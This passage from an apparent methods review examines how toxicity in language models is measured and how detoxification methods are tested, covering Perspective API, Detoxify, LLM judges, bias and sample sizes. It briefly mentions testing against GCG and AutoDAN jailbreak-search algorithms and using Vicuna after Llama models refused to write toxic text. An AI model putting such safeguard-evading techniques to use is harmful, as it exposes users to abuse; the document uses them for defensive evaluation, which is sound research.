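### RealToxicityPrompts and its two measures

Gehman and colleagues built RealToxicityPrompts from OpenWebText, a collection of English web pages that Reddit users linked to. They scored its sentences with Perspective API and took 25,000 from each quarter of the scale, since a random sample would contain few toxic sentences. They then cut each sentence in half and used the first half, about 12 tokens on average, as the prompt. Nearly 22,000 prompts were toxic by Perspective's score, and about 77,000 were not.

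Harmless prompts can also lead to toxic text, for example if they end with an unfinished phrase such as "full of". For 1,225 prompts, each of five unmodified models wrote at least one continuation that scored 0.9. Hard prompts like these make differences between methods easier to see, but they don't show how often a model would be toxic in ordinary use.

The usual procedure is to generate 25 continuations of each prompt. If sₚᵢ is the score of continuation i of prompt p, and there are N prompts, the two standard measures are

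expected maximum toxicity = (1/N) Σₚ maxᵢ sₚᵢ

toxicity probability = (number of prompts with maxᵢ sₚᵢ ≥ 0.5) / N

Suppose there are two prompts, and the most toxic continuation scores 0.9 for one and 0.3 for the other. The expected maximum toxicity is 0.6, and the toxicity probability is 0.5.

### Why the measures can disagree

Other studies report the average score, or the toxic fraction, which is the share of all continuations above a threshold. In this invented example, three methods each produce five continuations of one prompt:

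| Method | Scores | Average | Toxic fraction (threshold 0.5) | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.45, 0.45, 0.45, 0.45, 0.45 | 0.45 | 0% | 0.45 |
| B | 0.05, 0.05, 0.05, 0.05, 0.95 | 0.23 | 20% | 0.95 |
| C | 0.10, 0.10, 0.10, 0.55, 0.55 | 0.28 | 40% | 0.55 |

Each measure ranks the methods differently. Method B has the lowest average toxicity but the highest maximum, because most of its continuations are harmless and a few are very toxic. None of method A's continuations cross the threshold, although all of them come close.

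In Gehman and colleagues' results for toxic prompts, expected maximum toxicity and toxicity probability rank two methods differently, though by small margins. Banning a list of swear words gave a lower expected maximum toxicity than making non-toxic words more likely (0.68 against 0.70), but a higher toxicity probability (0.81 against 0.80).

The toxicity probability also depends on the number of continuations per prompt. Suppose a method halves the chance that any one continuation is toxic, from 4% to 2%. If the continuations are independent, the toxicity probability falls from 64% to 40% with 25 continuations per prompt, and from 18% to 10% with five. HELM, a benchmark that compares many language models, uses five, so its figures can't be compared with those from the original procedure.

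Goyal and colleagues scored one continuation per prompt, with the model always choosing the most likely token, and averaged the scores. This method is repeatable but leaves out the less likely continuations that users would sometimes see. *IF-GUIDE* uses the most toxic of 25 continuations per prompt, which makes its scores higher.

### Perspective API

Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, has offered Perspective API for free since 2017. It takes a short text and returns scores from 0 to 1 for toxicity and related attributes such as insults, threats and profanity. When Gehman and colleagues used it, its toxicity model had been trained on comments from Wikipedia, the *New York Times* and other news sites.

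They interpreted its score as a probability of toxicity. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye Perspective API*, object that Jigsaw normalised the scores on a dataset that was half toxic and half non-toxic. If a score s is correct for such a dataset, the probability in a collection where a share π of texts is toxic is

p = sπ / (sπ + (1 − s)(1 − π))

If a classifier correctly labels 90% of toxic texts and 90% of harmless ones, and 5% of all texts are toxic, then only about 32% of the texts it flags are toxic. This assumes that the toxic and harmless texts each resemble those in Jigsaw's dataset.

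Perspective may also be less reliable on machine-written text. RealToxicityPrompts reports that three of its researchers judged 100 web documents and 100 GPT-2 outputs. They agreed with Perspective on 88% of the documents but only 80% of the outputs.

Jigsaw retrained its toxicity model repeatedly without announcing every update. Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023) measured the effect by rescoring old text in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*. The number of RealToxicityPrompts prompts scored as toxic fell from 21,744 to 11,676 (a 46% fall, although the paper reports 49%). Rescoring the same text months after one detoxification method was published lowered the method's expected maximum toxicity from 33.2% to 23.6%. On HELM, an OpenAI model moved from 35th to 23rd place out of 37. A researcher who compared new scores with published ones could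 therefore mistake a scoring update for an improvement.

### The end of Perspective

Perspective, the scorer Lee and colleagues used, will close on 31 December 2026. After that, nobody will be able to repeat experiments like theirs with the same scorer. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* offers no direct help with moving to another tool.

Hartmann and colleagues surveyed 241 papers that use or study Perspective. They released Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets to preserve a fixed reference for old results. The archive can't provide scores for text that models write later. For new work, they recommend human labels where possible, or calibrated classifiers with public weights and clear version numbers.

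They found no classifier with both a fixed version and a clear description of what it measures. OpenAI's moderation service, for example, is free, but the model behind its "latest" label can change without the user's knowledge, which would recreate the problem with Perspective.

### Detoxify

Detoxify is the most widely used open alternative. Researchers can run it on their own computers and keep the same version, which avoids unannounced updates. But its training data comes from Jigsaw's three public competitions, so its scores reflect Jigsaw's definition of toxicity. Its documentation warns that it tends to score profanity as toxic "regardless of the tone or the intent of the author". A method that removes swear words will therefore get low toxicity scores from Detoxify even if the remaining text is just as hostile, as when GLOSS replaced a vulgar word with "posterior".

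### Language models as judges

A researcher can instead use a language model as the judge, giving it the text and a definition of toxicity and asking for a label. The judge can take the surrounding conversation into account, which Perspective could not do. Its labels depend on the wording of the prompt and the version of the model, so Hartmann and colleagues ask researchers to publish the judge's settings and prompts.

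Judges can seem accurate overall while treating groups differently. Wang and Song (2026), in *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, tested four language models on HateCheck, a set of 3,728 short test cases. All four had a balanced accuracy (the average of their accuracy on hateful and harmless cases) above 95%. Wang and Song then took 421 sentence templates and changed only the group, choosing from seven, including women, Muslims and immigrants. For each group g, they calculated

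excess error = average over templates of (e_g − ē_others)

where e_g is 1 if the model gets the sentence about that group wrong and 0 if it gets it right, and ē_others is the average for the other six groups. If a model misses only the sentence about women, that template adds 1 to the sum for women. If it also misses three of the other six versions, the template adds 0.5.

For hateful sentences about women, the excess error was 8.3 percentage points in Hy4 Preview and 4.4 in DeepSeek Flash. The models' explanations for these misses often described the sentence as a personal dislike, although the models classified the same words about another group as hate. Adding HateCheck's definition, which lists sex as a protected characteristic, did not eliminate the excess error.

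Using several models as judges may not help. All four models got the same case wrong 9.5 times as often as they would if their errors were independent. Many of these cases were abuse of individuals, which the models counted as hate speech and the HateCheck benchmark did not, so these shared errors reflect a broader definition of hate speech than the benchmark's.

### False alarms on dialect and identity

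Toxicity scorers often penalise African American English. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, a 2026 review, describes a 2019 study in which models trained on common hate-speech datasets were up to twice as likely to label tweets in this dialect offensive. Part of the problem came from the human labels, because annotators were less likely to call a tweet offensive if they knew its likely dialect.

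Ghimire (2025), in *How AI Fails*, tested toxic-bert, the classifier behind the original Detoxify, on 10,000 tweets that a program had labeled as African American English and 10,000 it had labeled as standard American English. The average toxicity score was 0.279 for the African American English tweets and 0.148 for the others. Some of the gap may reflect real differences in content, because Ghimire did not match the tweets by meaning or have people check them for toxicity.

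Naming a group can raise a score too. In early tests, Jigsaw found that Perspective rated "I am a gay man" as toxic. In one of Ghimire's examples, a sentence about a Christian man pointing a gun at a woman scored 0.68, and the same sentence about a Muslim man scored 0.90.

These errors can distort the results of a detoxification experiment. A model could lower its average toxicity score by avoiding a dialect or no longer mentioning gay people, without becoming any less hostile.

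### Missed hate and other languages

Scorers also miss hate that contains no obviously offensive words. Hartmann and colleagues report that Perspective systematically missed implicit hate speech, which often relies on background knowledge. *Toxic Bias* (2023) describes earlier work in which adding well-known antisemitic codes to a message substantially lowered its Perspective score. In *When to Invoke*, Ren, Luo and colleagues (2026) found that language models judged implicit hate inconsistently.

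Outside English, toxicity scores can be too high or too low. Perspective rated German text as significantly more toxic than text in other languages, according to *Toxic Bias*. But it gave an abusive Hindi word a score of only 0.10, compared with 0.97 for the same insult in English. Raising or lowering all scores can't fix both errors, so researchers need to test a scorer separately in each language. Detoxify covers only seven languages, while Perspective covered 18.

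### Datasets for subtler toxicity

Several datasets go beyond open profanity:

- The creators of ToxiGen wanted to correct detectors that relied on mentions of a group, and so flagged harmless statements and missed subtle hate, as *The Scales of Justitia* (2025) explains. For some of the text, they set a language model against a toxicity classifier during generation, which produced examples that several existing classifiers found hard to sort.
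- Implicit Hate covers statements that express hatred indirectly.
- ParaDetox has three polite rewrites for each toxic sentence, but many of the toxic sentences are openly rude.
- ParaTox, which Wang and colleagues made for CausalDetox, extends the idea of matched pairs to subtler hate. They had Vicuna-13B write a toxic and a non-toxic version of sentences from ToxiGen and Implicit Hate.

The "ToxiGen" and "Implicit Hate" results for CausalDetox come from ParaTox. Wang and colleagues used Vicuna to write the toxic versions of sentences because the Llama models they tried often refused. Vicuna produced a usable toxic version for 88.4% of the ToxiGen sentences and 99.6% of those from Implicit Hate. The missing pairs probably include some of the most aggressive sentences, and the remaining pairs reflect the kind of toxic text Vicuna produces.

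Even with better prompts, a weak scorer can miss toxic text. If a model continued a prompt from the Implicit Hate dataset with a politely worded stereotype, Detoxify could still give the continuation a low score.

### Circular measurement

The problem is worse when the feature and the scorer come from the same data, because both can have the same gaps. Suppose a model writes 100 toxic replies, 70 with profanity and 30 with polite abuse. A scorer that detects 90% of the profane replies and 10% of the polite ones flags 66 in total. The table shows two possible results of suppressing a profanity feature.

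| Result | Profane replies left | Polite abuse left | Replies the scorer counts | Fall in the count | Real fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 profane replies become harmless | 10 | 30 | 12 | 82% | 60% |
| 40 become harmless and 20 become polite abuse | 10 | 50 | 14 | 79% | 40% |

The scorer barely distinguishes the two results, although the second leaves half as many toxic replies again.

Several of the main studies have this problem to some degree:

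| Study | Source of the feature or training examples | Scorer | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | A probe trained on Jigsaw comments, which also steered the toxic half of the DPO pairs | Perspective API | Strong: Jigsaw's idea of toxicity at every stage |
| Yang and colleagues | A Jigsaw probe and the same DPO pairs | Detoxify | Strong: the probe and the scorer both learned from Jigsaw comments |
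| *IF-GUIDE* | Examples that Detoxify marked as toxic | Detoxify | Strong: the same classifier at both ends |
| Goyal and colleagues | A handwritten string of profanity | Detoxify | Partial: different sources, but both favour profanity |
| Wang and colleagues | ParaTox and ParaDetox pairs | Detoxify | Weaker: ToxiGen and Implicit Hate labels come from elsewhere |

Companies have created a similar loop by using Perspective to filter training data. If the filter wrongly removes text in a dialect, the model may write that dialect poorly, and its Perspective score won't show the problem.

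The methods can work even when the measurement is circular. In Lee and colleagues' examples, GPT-2 completed "You are such a piece of" with a swear word before DPO and with "work" afterwards, an improvement that is clear without a scorer. Yang and colleagues also reduced toxicity with a direction built from five vulgar and five friendly words, which needed no Jigsaw labels. The evidence that these methods reduce profanity is therefore good, but the evidence that they reduce polite threats or stereotypes is much weaker. Repeating a Perspective experiment with Detoxify adds little because the two scorers are so similar.

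Human ratings can provide a check on automated toxicity scores. Wang and colleagues had two people rate a sample of 60 outputs from LLaMA-3-8B without knowing which method had produced them. The average toxicity rating was 0.240 without steering, 0.203 with attention heads chosen by probe accuracy and 0.184 with heads chosen by PNS. Detoxify scores put the three in the same order, but the difference between no steering and PNS amounts to only three or four outputs in 60.

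## How to test whether a mitigation works

A toxicity score can fall even if a mitigation doesn't work, so a test plan should rule out other explanations for the drop. The researchers may have tuned the method to the test prompts, the model may now write garbled text, or the scorer may miss the kind of abuse that remains.

### Prompts the method has not seen

Researchers need three separate sets of text: one for finding the feature, one for choosing settings such as the steering strength, and one for measuring the result. If they choose the settings on the test prompts, some of the improvement will be luck. Fereidouni and colleagues kept 500 toxic prompts apart from the 10,000 examples they used to build GAPS, but picked the best steering strength from the scores on those 500. They also chose the cut-off for the AUROC test there, but this mattered little because toxicity in Gemma-3 stayed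 between 0.40% and 0.70% for all five cut-offs they tried. Testing on new prompts would show how much of the fall in toxicity from 6.52% came from picking the best strength.

A developer can check whether a mitigation depends on particular words by rewording each test prompt, for example by replacing a swear word with a polite insult. If toxicity falls for the original prompts but not for the reworded ones, the method has mainly suppressed profanity.

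Testing a mitigation on a dataset that wasn't used to build it is more demanding. Wang and colleagues built steering vectors for CausalDetox from ToxiGen sentences and applied them to Implicit Hate. In LLaMA-3-8B, toxicity fell from 0.299 to 0.216, almost the same as with vectors built from Implicit Hate (0.214). However, Vicuna-13B wrote the sentence pairs for both datasets, so the pairs may share its style. The ToxiGen vectors worked less reliably on ParaDetox, which has polite rewrites by people. They reduced toxicity as much as vectors built from ParaDetox in LLaMA-3-8B, but only about half as much in Mistral-7B.

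Test results should be reported separately for each language. Duan and colleagues tested GLOSS on Qwen3-8B using PolygloToxicityPrompts, a multilingual collection, and toxicity fell from 0.614 to 0.134. They report this as a single average, which could hide a language where the method fails. Because automatic scorers are less reliable outside English, native speakers should label a sample in each language.

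Ordinary prompts also can't show whether a method works against a determined user. Duan and colleagues tested GLOSS against GCG and AutoDAN, two algorithms that search for prompts to get round a model's safeguards, and toxicity stayed low. This test is fair only if the algorithm searches for prompts using the edited model, since prompts found using the original model might fail simply because the weights have changed.

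### Prompting and DPO at equal fluency

A developer needs to know whether a method works better than a simple instruction or standard fine-tuning. The comparison is fair only if all the methods do about the same damage to the text. The usual approach is to run each method at several strengths and compare settings that produce similarly fluent text.

Yang and colleagues steered Llama-3.1-8B by subtracting their probe direction from the last layer, and also trained a DPO version of the model. The two had similar log perplexity (2.72 with steering and 2.69 with DPO), so their toxicity scores can be compared. Toxicity was 0.335 with steering and 0.241 with DPO. DPO also preserved F1 better, so it was clearly the better method in this model.

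GLOSS did better against DPO, leaving much less toxicity in Qwen3-8B at a similar perplexity (11.38 and 11.28). It also beat a prompt reminding the model to behave responsibly, which left toxicity at 0.343. But the self-checking method mentioned earlier left slightly less toxicity than GLOSS (0.243 against 0.253) and hardly changed perplexity. Without the comparison to self-checking, GLOSS would look like the best choice for this model.

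The fluency measure needs checking too. Goyal and colleagues had GPT-4o mini rate the same 250 continuations three times, and the ratings matched 87.6% of the time. This shows that the ratings are not very erratic, but not that they are accurate.

### Random directions and shuffled labels

If the method subtracts a toxicity direction, researchers should repeat the experiment with many random directions of the same length. This tests whether any disturbance of that size would lower the toxicity score.

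Matching length also matters when comparing real directions. *Controlling Tool Use with Heading-Specific Activation Steering* (2026) matched the lengths of several directions meant to stop Llama-3.1-70B from using tools on mathematics problems. A probe direction that perfectly separated the two kinds of activation left an average tool-use score of 1.235. The difference of means, scaled to the same length, lowered it to 0.235, so length can't explain the gap.

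Shuffling the labels is a stricter control than a random direction, because the new direction still comes from real activations. Wang and colleagues tried a version of this with local steering, which averages the differences between pairs of similar sentences. They shuffled the non-toxic sentences among the pairs, and toxicity rose from 0.173 to 0.248, almost the unsteered level of 0.250. They concluded that the matching of the pairs was essential. Their published formula for the shuffled direction is

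Δ = (1/k) Σ [h(non-toxic sentence π(i)) − h(toxic sentence i)]

where h is a head's output, k is the number of pairs and π is the shuffled order. But shuffling the same sentences can't change this average. Suppose that the toxic sentences have values of 5 and 3, and their non-toxic partners have 2 and 1. The differences are −3 and −2, with an average of −2.5. After swapping the partners, they are −4 and −1, and the average is still −2.5. Something else must have differed between the two runs. For example, the actual method gives more weight to the most similar pairs, or the shuffling may have brought in sentences from outside the selected pairs. The result is therefore hard to interpret. A clearer control would swap the labels "toxic" and "non-toxic" at random, rebuild the direction and scale it to the original length.

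### Reversing the sign

If a direction controls toxicity, adding it should make text more toxic and subtracting it should make text less so. If both changes lower the toxicity score, the method is probably just disrupting the model.

In *Inference-Time Toxicity Mitigation in Protein Language Models*, Fernández Burda, Aranguri and colleagues (2026) studied ProGen2, which writes proteins as sequences of amino acids much as a language model writes text. "Toxic" here has its biological meaning of poisonous. The researchers found a toxicity direction by difference of means, then either added it or ablated it in every layer. A separate classifier predicted which of the resulting proteins were toxic.

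Both changes greatly reduced the share of toxic proteins. If the researchers had tried only ablation, they could easily have reported a successful mitigation. But the new proteins resembled natural ones less, and a structure-prediction program rated them less likely to fold into a stable shape, so the classifier probably found fewer toxins because the model was generating poorer proteins. Discarding the 100 least plausible of every 300 sequences did not prevent this.

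When Fernández Burda and colleagues changed one layer at a time, only the last layers behaved as expected, with more toxicity after adding the direction and less after ablating it. Probes could nevertheless detect toxicity well from the middle layers onwards. They had more success with a method that changes the model's output scores instead of its activations:

ℓ = ℓ_B + α(ℓ_B − ℓ_T)

Here ℓ_B is the ordinary model's score for each possible next amino acid, ℓ_T is the score from a copy trained on toxins, and α is the strength. This lowered the share of toxic proteins by 8 to 30 percentage points across four animal groups, mostly with little loss of quality.

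Language models have passed the sign test in some cases. *IF-GUIDE* found that toxicity in Pythia-1B rose steadily as the intervention went from subtracting the paper's direction to adding it. Researchers should run the test on mild prompts as well as hard ones, because the score has little room to rise when the text is already very toxic.

### How many responses to test

A test with too few responses can miss a real improvement or mistake luck for one. Suppose that a share p₁ of responses is toxic without the mitigation and p₂ with it. The number needed in each arm (with and without the mitigation) is about

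n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 sets the usual 5% significance level. The 0.84 gives 80% power, which means that the test has an 80% chance of detecting a fall of this size if it is real. For a fall from 1% to 0.5%,

n = 7.84 × (0.0099 + 0.004975) / 0.005² ≈ 4,700

Halving a rarer problem takes many more responses to detect:

| Toxic without the mitigation | Toxic with it | Responses needed in each arm |
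|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25% | 55 |
| 10% | 5% | 430 |
| 1% | 0.5% | 4,700 |
| 0.1% | 0.05% | 47,000 |

Toxic responses are rare in ordinary use, so measuring a mitigation's effect there takes a far larger test than measuring it with hard prompts.

The formula is for independent responses, but responses to the same prompt tend to be alike. With m responses per prompt and a correlation of ρ between them, the number of responses needed grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ. Fereidouni and colleagues generated ten responses to each of their 500 prompts. If ρ were 0.2, the factor would be 2.8, and their 5,000 responses would be equivalent to only about 1,800 independent ones. Using the same prompts in both arms recovers some of the lost precision.

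### Human ratings

Blind human ratings rule out improvements that appear only in the automatic scorer's results. A second automatic scorer is a weaker check. Goyal and colleagues rescored one set of outputs with Perspective API and found a correlation of 0.91 with Detoxify's scores, but both scorers can miss the same abuse.

The blind ratings of CausalDetox described earlier covered 60 prompts, 20 from each dataset, and both raters were among the paper's authors. The average toxicity rating was 0.240 for unmodified LLaMA-3-8B and 0.184 with CausalDetox. Wang and colleagues describe this as a 23.3% reduction and say it confirms their automatic results.

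The sample is too small to confirm them. Treating the two sets of 60 outputs as independent samples, the standard error of the difference is

√(0.240 × 0.760/60 + 0.184 × 0.816/60) ≈ 0.074

The difference is 0.056, which is smaller than its standard error. The 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of 0.20 to a rise of 0.09, so the ratings are compatible with a large improvement, no effect or a small deterioration. Detecting a true difference of this size with 80% power would take about 830 outputs per method.

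A paired analysis would be more sensitive because both methods continued the same prompts, but it still couldn't settle the question here. Even if four outputs had become harmless and none had become toxic, four changes in the same direction would occur by chance one time in eight.

The reported averages also don't match the number of ratings. Two yes-or-no ratings for each of 60 outputs make 120 ratings, so every average should be a multiple of 1/120. The closest multiple to 0.240 is 29/120, or 0.242, and neither 0.184 nor the 0.203 reported for heads chosen by accuracy fits either. Some ratings may be missing. Publishing the individual ratings would resolve the discrepancy and allow a paired analysis.

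### Questions about slurs, and later fine-tuning

A detoxified model should still be able to explain the history of a slur, help someone report abuse, or translate an insult in a novel. Testing such requests exposes methods that lower toxicity by making the model unable to discuss it. Goyal and colleagues read and judged a few such answers. In a scored test, raters who don't know which model wrote an answer would record whether it is correct, whether the model refused, and whether it garbled the offensive word. By the formula above, detecting a drop from 95% to 90% good answers takes about 430 questions for each model.

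The developer should include requests to write abuse in the test, which the model should refuse, because otherwise a model that answers everything would get a perfect score. The developer also needs to test general ability, since a mitigation can reduce it. CausalDetox at its standard settings lowered accuracy on GSM8K, a school mathematics test, by 3.5 to 5.5 percentage points in the four main models.

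Retesting after further fine-tuning shows whether the improvement lasts when someone adapts the model. The new training data should include harmless text that the model did not write, since that is what most companies would use. The test needs more than one run because results vary with the random seed. For a method that acts on a direction during generation, the developer should test the fine-tuned model with both the old direction and one newly found in its weights. If only the new direction works, users can keep the method but have to find the direction again after each round of training.

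### Testing a detector

Two detectors' recall figures are comparable only at the same false positive rate. The developer should set the threshold on one collection of harmless text and check the false positive rate on another. At a rate of 1%, 10,000 harmless texts produce about 100 flags, enough to measure the rate to within about a fifth of its value. At 0.1%, the same precision requires 100,000 harmless texts. Measuring a recall of 80% to within four percentage points requires about 400 toxic texts.

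Planted test cases are texts with known labels that the developer adds to normal traffic. They test the whole process, including the software that passes flags to reviewers. They should include polite threats the detector ought to flag and quotations it ought to let through. Planted cases can only reveal failures that someone thought to test for, so a good result on them doesn't establish overall recall.

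Before acting on flags, the developer can run a trial that only records them. This shows how many users the system would have interrupted, and reviewers can label a sample to estimate how many interruptions would have been mistakes. Cunningham and colleagues found that their system would have refused 0.05% of a month of real traffic. A trial can't show how people will react to blocking, for example by rewording their insults, so the developer has to measure recall again after launch.

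Estimating misses requires labels for unflagged text. In the earlier example, 1,000 toxic responses were hidden among 986,050 unflagged ones. Suppose that 600 of them are among the 20,000 responses that scored just below the threshold. A random sample of 1,000 from that group would contain about 30 toxic responses, so the developer would correctly estimate 600 for the whole group. Now suppose that a sample of 3,000 from the other 966,050 contains none. That doesn't mean there are none to find. When a sample of n contains no cases, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, which here is 0.1%, or 966 responses. With 4,000 correct flags, recall could be anywhere from

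4,000 / (4,000 + 600 + 966) = 72% to 4,000 / (4,000 + 600) = 87%

A developer who checked only the responses near the threshold would report 87%, when the true figure in this example is 80%.

### Testing human review

Agreement between reviewers rules out decisions that depend mostly on who happened to read the text. The percentage of matching decisions can be misleading when most texts are harmless. The CausalDetox raters agreed on toxicity 87% of the time, but they rated only about 21% of outputs toxic. Two people who each marked a random 21% as toxic would agree 67% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

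κ = (0.87 − 0.67) / (1 − 0.67) ≈ 0.61

A kappa of 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement, so 0.61 is good but leaves plenty of disagreement. For reclaimed slurs and dialect, the developer should also check whether reviewers from different groups differ systematically in their judgments.

A second reviewer should judge a random sample of cases without seeing the first decision. The share of decisions reversed is an estimate of how often review goes wrong. Appeals are a poor substitute because users rarely appeal when a reviewer wrongly lets their abuse through.

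The developer should measure time to action from when the text appears, not from when a reviewer opens the case. The average may not reveal a few very slow decisions, so the developer should also report how long the slowest 5% of decisions took and how many people read the text in the meantime.

Finally, review may correct individual cases without making later text less toxic. To find out, a developer could train two copies of the detector or model, one with the reviewers' corrections and one without, and randomly assign users to them. Comparing this month's flags with last month's would not work, because a more sensitive detector raises more flags even if toxicity is falling. The test has to be large, since detecting a drop in the toxic share from, for example, 0.5% to 0.4% would take about 70,000 responses in each group.

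### How the main studies compare

The table applies the checks for prevention to five studies. "Partly" means that the researchers ran a weaker version of the check.

| Check | Yang and colleagues (activation editing) | Goyal and colleagues (SAE steering) | Wang and colleagues (CausalDetox) | Duan and colleagues (GLOSS) | Fereidouni and colleagues (GAPS) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Settings chosen on separate prompts | Failed: apparently chosen on the test prompts | Failed: best feature chosen on the test prompts | Partly: heads and vectors chosen on separate data | Partly: directions found on separate text, but settings compared on test prompts | Partly: strength chosen on the test prompts |
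| Another kind of toxic text | Omitted | Omitted | Passed on implicit hate, in English only | Passed on a second set of prompts | Omitted |
| Prompting and DPO at equal fluency | Partly: less toxicity than DPO but lower F1; no prompting | Partly: beat both at high strengths, but fluency not matched | Omitted | Mixed: beat DPO, but self-checking did about as well | Omitted |
| Random control | Omitted in the main experiments | Omitted | Passed with random heads | Passed with a random subspace | Omitted |
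| Reversed sign | Passed: opposite changes raised toxicity | Omitted | Omitted | Partly: amplifying toxic neurons raised toxicity in a smaller model | Omitted |
| Questions about slurs | Omitted | Partly: judged by reading a few answers | Omitted | Omitted | Omitted |
| Retest after later fine-tuning | Omitted | Omitted | Omitted | Omitted | Omitted |
| Blind human ratings | Omitted | Omitted | Inconclusive: too few outputs | Omitted | Omitted |

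Several of the gaps would take little computing time to fill. Goyal and colleagues' test uses only one short continuation for each of 1,199 prompts, and it could be repeated with random SAE features or with the sign reversed. These controls would be most useful for GPT-2 Small, because strong steering garbled its text.
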